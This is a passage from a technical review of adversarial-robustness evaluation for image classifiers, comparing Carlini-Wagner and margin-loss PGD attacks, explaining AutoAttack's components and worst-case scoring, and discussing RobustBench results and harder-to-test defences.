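*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, reports even higher figures. It lists a C&W attack on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity distance of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, but doesn't give the attack's $c$, $\kappa$ or number of steps. The table compares two TRADES networks trained with different penalty weights.

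| Attack | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.64% | 84.92% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84.49% | 81.55% |
| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |
| C&W | 84.03% | 81.24% |

The C&W results are within half a point of those for L-BFGS and the L2 version of DeepFool, both of which look for the smallest L2 change. The L-infinity attacks lower accuracy by 20 to 40 points more. The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues ran the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and then counted only the adversarial examples in which no pixel value had changed by more than 0.031.

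Such a test misses many errors within the budget. Suppose an image has two pixels and the wrong class trails by 0.11 logits. Raising the first pixel reduces this gap by 3 logits per unit, and raising the second reduces it by 1. An L2 attack would raise the pixels by 0.033 and 0.011, because that combination closes the gap with the smallest L2 distance. The first change exceeds the budget of 0.031, so the attack counts as a failure. Yet raising both pixels by 0.0275 would close the gap within the budget. An L-infinity attack would find that solution, but an L2 attack misses it because minimizing L2 distance puts most of the change where it has the most effect.

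The C&W row even ranks the two networks in the wrong order. The network with the smaller penalty has the higher accuracy under C&W, but PGD shows that its accuracy at this budget is at most 49.14%. The C&W figures mostly reflect the networks' ordinary accuracy, which is only about four points higher.

The same table has a C&W result for MNIST of 99.46% at an L2 distance of 0.005. Carlini and Wagner's own attack needed an average L2 distance of 1.36 on an undefended MNIST network, even for the easiest target class, so almost any network would look robust at a limit of 0.005 in the same units. The listed 0.005 is probably an L2 distance scaled by the number of pixels, since Athalye and colleagues fooled a defended network on 45% of images at the same listed distance.

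### The full attack

When researchers do run the search over $c$, the natural result is a distance for each image. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports the L2 attack this way, giving the mean L2 distance with $\kappa$ set to zero and listing the number of search steps and the iterations per step. For FGSM and PGD, which have a budget, it plots accuracy curves instead.

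Other papers report a success rate. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tests a medical-imaging network with the L2 attack and a $\kappa$ of 0.01. The attack succeeded less often than the single-step fast gradient method, but its changes were harder to see. If the L2 attack had no limit on distance, its lower success rate suggests that $c$ may have been too small or that the attack may have run for too few iterations.

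Researchers can also convert the distances into robust accuracy at one budget. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues did so in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the paper that introduced robust self-training. They ran a Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, searching over the attack's settings, and reported accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Network | No attack | Lowest accuracy under PGD | CW |
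|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 47.8% |

Robust self-training and TRADES look equally robust in the CW column but are seven points apart under PGD. With only 1,000 images, chance could shift each CW figure by about three points, too little to explain the gap of almost ten points between the PGD and CW figures for TRADES. The Carlini-Wagner attack must have missed many errors that PGD found.

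The CW figure in the bottom row seems to come from a different attack. The row's other two figures match those that Mądry and colleagues published, and their CW result, 46.8%, came from PGD with the margin loss. Carmon and colleagues give 47.8%, so they may have taken it from another set of results by the same group. If so, the CW column contains results from both the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD with the margin loss.

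TRADES appears in all three of these papers, so its CW figures can stand side by side.

| Attack behind the CW figure | Lowest accuracy under PGD in the same paper | CW figure |
|---|---|---|
| Probably the L2 attack with an L-infinity limit | 56.4% | 81.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack with a search over settings | 55.4% | 65.0% |
| PGD with the margin loss, 100 steps | 56.1% | 54.2% |

Wu and colleagues trained their own network, while Carmon and colleagues probably used the one that Zhang and colleagues had released. The networks' accuracies under PGD are within about one point of each other, so the 27-point range in the CW figures must come almost entirely from differences between the attacks. Each CW figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest of the three is the best estimate.

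### A table from 2026

It can be hard to tell which attack a recent paper used. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes HICAT, a training method that discourages a network from relying on misleading backgrounds. The paper describes the C&W attack using the original objective, with a squared L2 distance, a constant $c$ and a $\kappa$, so a reader would naturally assume that the C&W column in its results comes from a minimum-norm attack.

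The experiments suggest a fixed-budget attack instead. Luo and colleagues write that they measured robust accuracy under L-infinity limits with PGD, C&W and AutoAttack. The heading above all the attack columns for CIFAR-10 gives a budget of 8/255. They also ran C&W at six budgets from 1/255 to 24/255, and in another test they kept the budget at 8/255 and increased the number of steps from 10 to 500. The settings they give for the C&W column don't include $c$, $\kappa$ or the number of steps.

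The results also fit this reading. HICAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 61.11% under 50 steps of PGD, 56.59% under C&W and 54.56% under AutoAttack. For all eight methods compared, accuracy under C&W is 1.6 to 4.6 points lower than under PGD and 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues' CW∞ accuracies also fall between their PGD and AutoAttack accuracies. The L2 attack on TRADES, by contrast, left accuracy close to its ordinary level.

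The column therefore most likely contains results from PGD with the margin loss, which would mean the printed formula describes an attack that Luo and colleagues did not run. This is still an inference. An L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack could produce similar figures if its search worked well, though it would be odd to test it by fixing the budget and varying the number of steps.

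*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) raises a similar question. It reports about 60% accuracy under PGD and 50% under C&W, and attributes the difference to the attacks' objectives, on the grounds that PGD pushes an image towards any wrong class while C&W looks for the easiest one. This fairly describes how cross-entropy differs from the margin loss. PGD with the margin loss and an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack both use that loss, so the label and the explanation are not enough to identify which attack was run.

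### Default settings in attack software

Even when a paper names the Carlini-Wagner attack correctly, the attack's settings can vary, and many researchers use a program's defaults. The program *attack_cw.py*, which Carmon and colleagues released with their paper, adapts the Foolbox library's L2 attack to the L-infinity distance. By default, it tries five values of $c$, starting at 0.01, with a $\kappa$ of zero. For each $c$, it lowers the threshold on pixel changes by at least 10% at a time and allows up to 1,000 iterations at each threshold. It returns the L-infinity distance for every image, so a user must compare these distances with a budget to get a percentage.

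Five values of $c$ are too few for a precise search. After each failure the program multiplies $c$ by ten, until one value succeeds and it can start halving the interval. Suppose an image needs a $c$ of at least 5. The program tries 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, then uses its last attempt on 5.5, halfway between 1 and 10. If the image needs a $c$ of 200, the program stops after failing at 100 and finds no adversarial example. That image then counts as robust at every budget, unless the user notices the failed run.

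Other settings differ widely from these. Most implementations in AttackBench default to 10,000 iterations for each value of $c$, whereas the MadNet tests used 1,000 iterations and a single value of $c$. All of these could appear in a table as "C&W with $\kappa = 0$".

Readers also can't tell from a library function's name exactly which attack was run. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox gave the Carlini-Wagner name to a fixed-budget attack, and different implementations of the L2 attack scored very differently in AttackBench. A paper should therefore state the library, its version and every setting, including defaults.

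### How to identify the attack

The most useful details are the norm, the budget, the loss, the number of steps, $c$, $\kappa$ and the number of restarts. The table gives their usual form for each attack.

| Detail | PGD with the margin loss | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Usually L-infinity | Usually L2 |
| Budget | Fixed before the attack | None during the attack |
| Loss | Margin loss alone | Distance plus c times the margin loss |
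| Steps | Often 20 to 100 | Often 1,000 to 10,000 for each value of c |
| c | None | Starting value and number of search steps |
| κ | Hardly affects a direct attack | Increases the distance if above zero |
| Restarts | Number of random starts | Often none |
| Result | Robust accuracy | Distance, or accuracy after conversion |

The clearest sign of the Carlini-Wagner attack is a stated value of $c$ or number of binary search steps. One search step means that $c$ was fixed. A budget in the column heading suggests PGD with the margin loss, but the TRADES table shows that someone may have applied the limit after running the attack. In that case, it is worth checking whether the attack minimised the norm used in the limit. The norms probably differ if the CW figure is close to the ordinary accuracy while the PGD figure is far below it.

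The number of restarts can matter as much as the loss. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, increasing PGD restarts from one to eight lowered robust accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9% on a set of pet photographs. A CW figure from a single start could be just as misleading for this kind of network, especially if, like this one, it processes each image with some randomness.

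All of these details fit in a caption. A PGD caption could read "PGD with the margin loss, L-infinity, ε = 8/255, 100 steps of 2/255, five random starts, all 10,000 test images". A Carlini-Wagner caption could read "Carlini-Wagner attack, L2, untargeted, κ = 0, nine search steps from c = 0.01, 10,000 iterations each, median distance over 1,000 test images, no failed runs".

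## AutoAttack: a fixed set of attacks scored by the worst case

A full list of settings lets other researchers repeat an evaluation, but the designers of a defence still choose and tune the attacks themselves. Croce and Hein argued in 2020 that this made it very hard to judge a new defence without an independent test. Even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could overestimate robustness, because every existing procedure needed tuning for each new defence. Most papers relied on PGD or weaker attacks such as FGSM. PGD can fail because of a poor step size or a vanishing cross-entropy gradient, and a second attack of the same kind will often fail for the same reason.

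Croce and Hein therefore combined four different attacks and fixed all their settings in advance. They called the combination AutoAttack, often shortened to AA in tables of robust accuracy. It tests one budget at a time, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

| Attack | What it looks for | What it uses | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any error within the budget | Gradients | 1 run of 100 steps |
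| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | A chosen wrong class within the budget | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | The nearest point of a chosen wrong class | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any error within the budget | Output scores only | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

A step of Auto-PGD takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a step of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass. AutoAttack therefore needs about 9,700 passes for an image that withstands all four attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, with 20 values of $c$ and 10,000 iterations for each, needs about 400,000 passes for a single target class.

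### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps on several adversarially trained networks, and at most step sizes the loss levelled off after a few steps. Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted region and shortens them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of steps.

Auto-PGD also has momentum, which means that each step continues part of the previous movement:

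$$z^{k+1} = P\big(x^k + \eta\, s^k\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = P\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

Here $P$ is the projection back into the budget and the valid pixel range, and $\eta$ is the step size. For an L-infinity budget, $s^k$ is the sign of the gradient.

Suppose a pixel has just moved from level 98 to level 102, well inside its permitted range, and the step size is 4 levels. If the gradient still points upwards, ordinary PGD and Auto-PGD both move the pixel to 106. If the gradient has reversed, ordinary PGD moves it back to 98, but Auto-PGD moves it only to 100 because of its momentum.

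The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, enough to take a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Auto-PGD reviews it at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the run, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

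- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not increased since then.

The attack keeps its initial step size at the first checkpoint only if it raised the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 steps. The second condition catches cycles. If the loss rises for three steps and falls back to its starting value on the fourth, 75% of the steps have raised it, but the attack makes no progress.

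After halving the step size, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the step size falls from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/128$. At a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, it falls from 16 colour levels to a sixteenth of a level.

The checkpoints depend on the length of the run, so a run of 1,000 steps keeps its initial step size until at least step 220. Its loss rises more slowly at first than in a shorter run but ends higher. A long run stopped after 100 steps therefore differs from a run planned for 100 steps.

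Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three step sizes, on 43 networks. Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were networks on which PGD did best with a constant step size of $2\epsilon$. With steps that large, PGD amounts to a random search partly guided by the gradient, so its success on these networks suggests that their defences mask their gradients.

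### The DLR loss

The difference of logits ratio loss, or DLR loss, solves the margin loss's problem with rescaled logits. If $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x') = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_y}{Z(x')_{(1)} - Z(x')_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin loss $M(x')$. Dividing it by a positive gap keeps its sign, so the DLR loss is also positive exactly when the model misclassifies $x'$.

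For logits of 10, 8, 1 and 0, with the correct class first, the margin loss is −2, the gap is $10 - 1 = 9$, and the DLR loss is $-2/9$. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the margin to −200 and the gap to 900, so the DLR loss is still $-2/9$. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either.

The division also changes the direction of the gradient, because the gap depends on the image too. In the example, the gradient of the margin loss weights the runner-up's logit by 1, the correct class's by −1 and the others by 0. The gradient of the DLR loss weights the runner-up's logit by 9/81, the correct class's by −7/81 and the third-highest by −2/81. Maximising the DLR loss therefore also pushes down the third-highest logit, which favours images on which only two classes compete.

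AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which compares the correct class with a target $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x') = \frac{Z(x')_t - Z(x')_y}{Z(x')_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Z(x')_{(3)} + Z(x')_{(4)}\big)}$$

The formula includes the fourth-highest logit so that the loss is not constant when the target is the third-highest class. If the denominator were $Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}$, the loss for that target would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. In the example, the targeted loss for the third class changes with the logits and equals $-9/9.5$.

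The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which covers every wrong class on a dataset with ten classes. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the untargeted attack had five runs and the targeted one had nine. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better.

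### FAB

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) is a minimum-norm attack like the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it has no constant $c$. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, treat the logits as linear around the current image, as DeepFool does, and calculate where the decision boundary would be. For each wrong class, the estimated distance is the correct class's lead over that class divided by the size of the lead's gradient. FMN uses the same estimate until it finds an error. In the linear example from the search over $c$, the estimate is 2/4. Making the logits 100 times larger leaves it unchanged, at 200/400, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack would need a new $c$.

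Each step of FAB works as follows:

1. Pick the wrong class with the nearest estimated boundary. The targeted version uses its target class instead.
2. Find the point on this boundary nearest to the current image, and the point on it nearest to the original image. Both points must have valid pixel values.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, going slightly too far in order to cross the real boundary.
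4. If the network misclassifies the result, save it if it is the closest error so far, then move a tenth of the way back towards the original.

DeepFool uses only the point nearest to the current image, so it doesn't try to stay close to the original. Suppose a black image has two pixels, both at 0, and the network misclassifies the image once their values add up to 1. The nearest error is at (0.5, 0.5), an L2 distance of 0.707 from the original. If DeepFool starts from (0.9, 0), it moves to (0.95, 0.05) and stops there, at a distance of 0.951 from the original.

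FAB gives the point nearest to the original a weight equal to the current image's distance from the boundary divided by the sum of the current and original images' distances, up to a cap. The distances here are 0.071 and 0.707, so the weight is about 0.09 and FAB moves to (0.91, 0.09), which is 0.914 from the original. If we leave out the slight overshoot and count a tie as an error, this distance falls to 0.851 after the second step and 0.713 after the tenth.

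After its last step, FAB searches the line between its best result and the original image for a misclassified image closer to the original. AutoAttack then counts the result as a success only if its distance from the original is within the budget.

Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much computation and memory on a dataset with 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses the targeted version, which needs only the gradients of the logits for the target class and the correct class.

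### Square Attack

The first three attacks all depend on gradients. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a black-box attack that needs only the network's output scores. The attack picks a square patch at a random position and changes the pixels inside it as far as the budget allows. It keeps the change if the margin loss improves and undoes it otherwise. The patches start large and shrink during the search.

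Square Attack's random search works even if the gradient is zero or misleading. One of the defences that Croce and Hein tested, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes the logits jump as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial examples against this defence and left its accuracy at 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced the accuracy to 20.4%. Square Attack can also be much weaker than a gradient-based attack. Against an ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks, it left accuracy at 88.6%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

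### Scoring by the worst case

AutoAttack combines the results of its attacks image by image. The table shows this for two attacks on five images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | correct | error |
| 2 | error | error | error |
| 3 | correct | error | error |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct |
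| 5 | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Each attack fools two images, but together they fool three, so the combined score is 40%, lower than the 60% that each attack gives alone. The combined score would have been 60% if both attacks had fooled the same two images, and 20% if they had fooled four different ones. A reader therefore can't work out the combined score from the two separate scores.

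The same thing happened with a CIFAR-10 network defended by bilateral adversarial training, which alters both the images and their labels during training. Its accuracy was 59.09% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 33.61% under Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, 31.19% under FAB and 64.22% under Square Attack. The combined score was 29.35%. On 184 of the 10,000 test images, FAB, the strongest single attack, failed but another attack succeeded.

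This scoring also saves time, because each attack needs to run only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed. In the five-image example, attack B could skip images 1 and 2.

### The re-evaluation of 49 defended networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers, 43 of them trained for L-infinity robustness and 6 for L2. All but one scored below their published robust accuracy. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8.

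The one exception was a network trained to have a nearly linear loss around each image. It scored 52.84%, compared with a published 52.81%. Its designers had attacked it with a PGD variant, using 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, in order of published robust accuracy.

| Defence | No attack | Published | AutoAttack |
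|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 92.8% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial pre-training | 87.1% | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 18.5% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Class separation (Mustafa and colleagues) | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% |

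AutoAttack changes the defences' ranking as well as their scores. Bilateral adversarial training has the highest published figure in the table, almost 20 points above PGD training, but falls 17 points below it under AutoAttack. Feature scattering, which chooses training perturbations by their effect on a whole batch of images, also falls behind PGD training. Robust self-training, adversarial pre-training and TRADES, which build on adversarial training, each lose only about three points.

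Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which could explain a small difference but not a drop of 30 points. Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks. Some designers did not reply or could not supply a model, so the 49 networks are not a random sample of published defences.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences. Its organisers run the evaluation themselves. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet.

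All entries for a dataset and norm are tested with the same attack, so their scores are much easier to compare than CW results from different papers. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard as of April 2026, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The top network, which is much larger and was trained with 300 million synthetic images, reaches 73.71%.

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence in principle: networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that give random answers, and networks that run an optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that these features usually obstruct attacks without making a network much more robust, and that testing them properly requires an attack designed for each defence.

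The leaderboard also has a column for the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, this is usually the AutoAttack score or slightly less. Several designers added a further targeted attack to AutoAttack, and it lowered their CIFAR-10 scores by 0.13 points at most. Other networks show much larger gaps:

| CIFAR-10 network | AutoAttack | Lowest known | What the stronger evaluation added |
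|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, best network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Images transferred from a related network |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, which can remove the gradient information that an attack needs. It would lead the CIFAR-10 leaderboard if scored by AutoAttack alone, but it ranks second under the stronger attack. The same happens on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where a MeanSparse network's score falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the leader's 42.66%.

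AutoAttack can warn that a score may be too high. Its developers added automatic checks in September 2021, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. A copy of the code on Hugging Face checks for random outputs, an unexpected range of outputs, optimisation during classification and too few classes for the targeted attacks. RobustBench marks the scores of the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all as potentially unreliable, but not those of MeanSparse, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a score is right.

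### Full and shortened versions in recent papers

AutoAttack is still a standard test in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack its standard tool. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses AutoAttack to keep the focus on network design rather than on how to attack each network.

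Researchers can shorten the test by using fewer images. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 1,000, and Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, used 5,000. A sample of 1,000 is enough to detect large differences between networks, but too small to rank defences whose robust accuracy differs by one percentage point.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses PGD and AutoAttack to generate adversarial images on a substitute network, then tests them on Tent, a method that adapts a network to new data during use. Tent's accuracy was 4.98% on the PGD images and 2.69% on the AutoAttack images. The attacks had no access to the network under test, so these figures are not white-box robust accuracies.

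Other papers cite AutoAttack without running it on their own defence. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* cites the results for the 49 networks as evidence that the robustness reported for published defences is often inflated, but tests its own networks only with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Defences that need a different test

Randomised defences need changes to both the attacks and the scoring. When Croce and Hein tested such defences, they averaged 20 gradients before each step of Auto-PGD, and Square Attack kept a change only if it improved the average loss over 20 passes. They left out FAB because its images lie almost on the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer. They used untargeted losses, and cross-entropy did best in all nine evaluations, probably because it keeps lowering the correct class's probability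 after the first error. All nine scores were below the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points.

A single check is also not enough to tell whether an attack has beaten a randomised defence. Suppose the first attack produces an image that the network misclassifies 20% of the time, and a later attack could produce one that it misclassifies 90% of the time. If the network happens to misclassify the first image during the check, AutoAttack saves that image and skips the later attack. When the researcher tests the saved image again, the network will probably classify it correctly.

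A 2025 paper on random defences addresses this problem with *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the program. It tests every image several times and keeps the one that fools the network most reliably, a change the GitHub user LYMDLUT (2024) had proposed for the original program. Croce and Hein had already scored random defences similarly in their paper, by choosing the attack that did best on average over five runs.

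Defences with dummy classes exploit AutoAttack's definition of an error. They add output classes that draw in adversarial images, and the finished system converts a dummy answer back into a real class. If an attack changes a picture of a cat until the highest logit belongs to the dummy class for cats, AutoAttack records an error and stops, but the system still answers "cat". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack both overestimate the robustness of these defences because they only look for an input on which some other logit exceeds the correct one. A useful attack on these defences has to make the whole system give a wrong answer.

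Defences whose output changes abruptly are also hard to test. Wang presents a classifier that compares an image's features with class centres, which depend partly on the network's first guesses for a batch of images. A tiny change to one image can alter a guess and shift a centre. Wang therefore ran Auto-PGD on two substitutes, the original classifier and a smoothed copy of the new one, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. Wang also ran Square Attack directly on the defence, and reported the lowest accuracy from all the attacks.

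By this measure, the new classifier raised the robust accuracy of what appears to be RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network from 74.1% to 76.4%. The gain is uncertain. The unmodified network scores 73.71% under the full AutoAttack, so Wang's test seems slightly weaker even on an ordinary classifier. The description also suggests that Wang took the lowest of the separate accuracies. If so, counting image by image could give a lower figure for the new classifier, as in the five-image example, where two scores of 60% became 40%.

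## Why CW is reported separately and what it adds

AutoAttack has been available since 2020, but many defence papers still include a CW column beside it. Luo and colleagues, for example, call AutoAttack the default benchmark for defences but also report CW results. In such tables, CW usually means PGD with the margin loss, run at the same budget as the PGD column.

Defence papers tend not to explain why they report CW separately. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) test their networks with PGD, Auto-PGD, CW and AutoAttack. They give a reason only for using AutoAttack, which they say is a combination of attacks that reliably reflects robustness.

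The best reason to report CW separately is that it uses a different loss. Adversarial training usually generates its training examples using PGD with cross-entropy, and the PGD column usually comes from the same attack. A network can score well on PGD because it resists attacks that maximise cross-entropy, even if other perturbations within the budget still cause errors. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue that there is "no universally superior objective" for PGD, which is a reason to test with more than one.

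A separate CW result also lets readers compare a new defence with older ones. According to *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020), earlier papers most often tested defences with FGSM, PGD and CW. But the comparison is only fair if both papers ran the same attack under the name CW.

The CW column also takes little computation to produce. One run of 100 steps uses 200 passes through the network per image, about a fiftieth of the number AutoAttack makes for an image that withstands all its attacks.

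### The same attack with three losses

Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the margin loss and the untargeted DLR loss on the same networks. Each run had 100 steps and five random starts, so only the loss differed. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of the CIFAR-10 networks, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss | AutoAttack |
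|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.6 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 55.1 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.9 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 55.9 | 44.1 | 44.6 | 43.5 |
| Pang and colleagues, without it | 85.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 54.8 | 53.0 | 48.4 | 34.2 |
| Feature scattering | 62.0 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 36.6 |
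| Adversarial interpolation | 69.4 | 64.4 | 49.4 | 36.5 |

The choice of loss changes the results for PGD training and TRADES by about a point, in opposite directions for the two defences. Differences this small are usual. Croce and Hein tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks at these budgets, and on 21 of them cross-entropy and the margin loss gave results within two points of each other. Where cross-entropy was stronger, its advantage was at most 1.3 points.

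Attacks that use cross-entropy fail on the networks by Atzmon and by Pang, but attacks that use the margin loss succeed. Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained their networks with a replacement for cross-entropy. Without adversarial training, their network appears to keep 85.6% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack, but an attack with the margin loss reduces its accuracy to 0.1%. A column of CW results would have exposed this weakness.

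The margin loss also overestimates the robustness of the last three defences in the table. Sensible adversarial training, which stops each training attack once the loss passes a threshold, scores 54.8% with cross-entropy and 53.0% with the margin loss. That gap is hardly larger than the one for TRADES, so a reader with only these two columns would see nothing wrong, but the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is almost 19 points below its margin-loss score. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, which mixes images and labels to make its training examples, do score lower with the margin loss than with cross-entropy, but most of the overestimate remains.

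Of the 28 networks, 10 score more than five points higher under cross-entropy alone than under AutoAttack. Taking the lower of the cross-entropy and margin figures reduces this to 7, so by this rough measure the CW column corrects three of the ten serious overestimates.

Croce and Hein tested 43 networks for L-infinity robustness. Under Auto-PGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the DLR loss. They also compared the margin and DLR losses on each network, using the best result from any version of PGD. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better. On networks trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

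### Imbalanced gradients

Following the gradient of the margin loss both raises the strongest wrong class's logit and lowers the correct class's. Ma and colleagues found that on some defended networks the gradient of one logit outweighs that of the other and leads the attack in a poor direction, a problem they call imbalanced gradients.

A model with a single input shows how this can happen. The input starts at 0, and the attack may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Both logits change linearly between the positions in the table.

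| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class's logit | 7 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Correct class's logit | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Margin loss | +1 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Moving right from 0 lowers the logit of the correct class by 1 per unit and that of the wrong class by only 0.5. The margin loss therefore rises, so PGD moves right and gets stuck where both logits level off. The model still classifies the input correctly there, because the only errors lie near −2. An attack that ignored the correct class and only raised the wrong class's logit would move left from the start and find them.

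In this example, a random start below −1 would also lead to an error. Such starts seem to be much rarer on real images, which have thousands of colour values. Ma and colleagues ran PGD from 100 starts, with 400 steps each, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network trained with adversarial interpolation was 70.7% accurate under this attack, compared with 72.5% under ordinary PGD.

### The margin decomposition attack

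To get around the problem, Ma and colleagues split the margin loss into its two parts. Their margin decomposition attack works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, follow only one part of the loss. One run raises the strongest wrong class's logit, and the next lowers the correct class's.
3. For the remaining 80 steps, follow the full margin loss.
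4. Repeat from new random points and keep the input with the highest loss.

In both stages, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks to zero. The table compares the attack with PGD, AutoAttack, and an L-infinity attack labelled CW, all at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | PGD | CW | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 45.32% | 51.49% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
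| TRADES | 54.98% | 55.07% | 52.74% | 52.54% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
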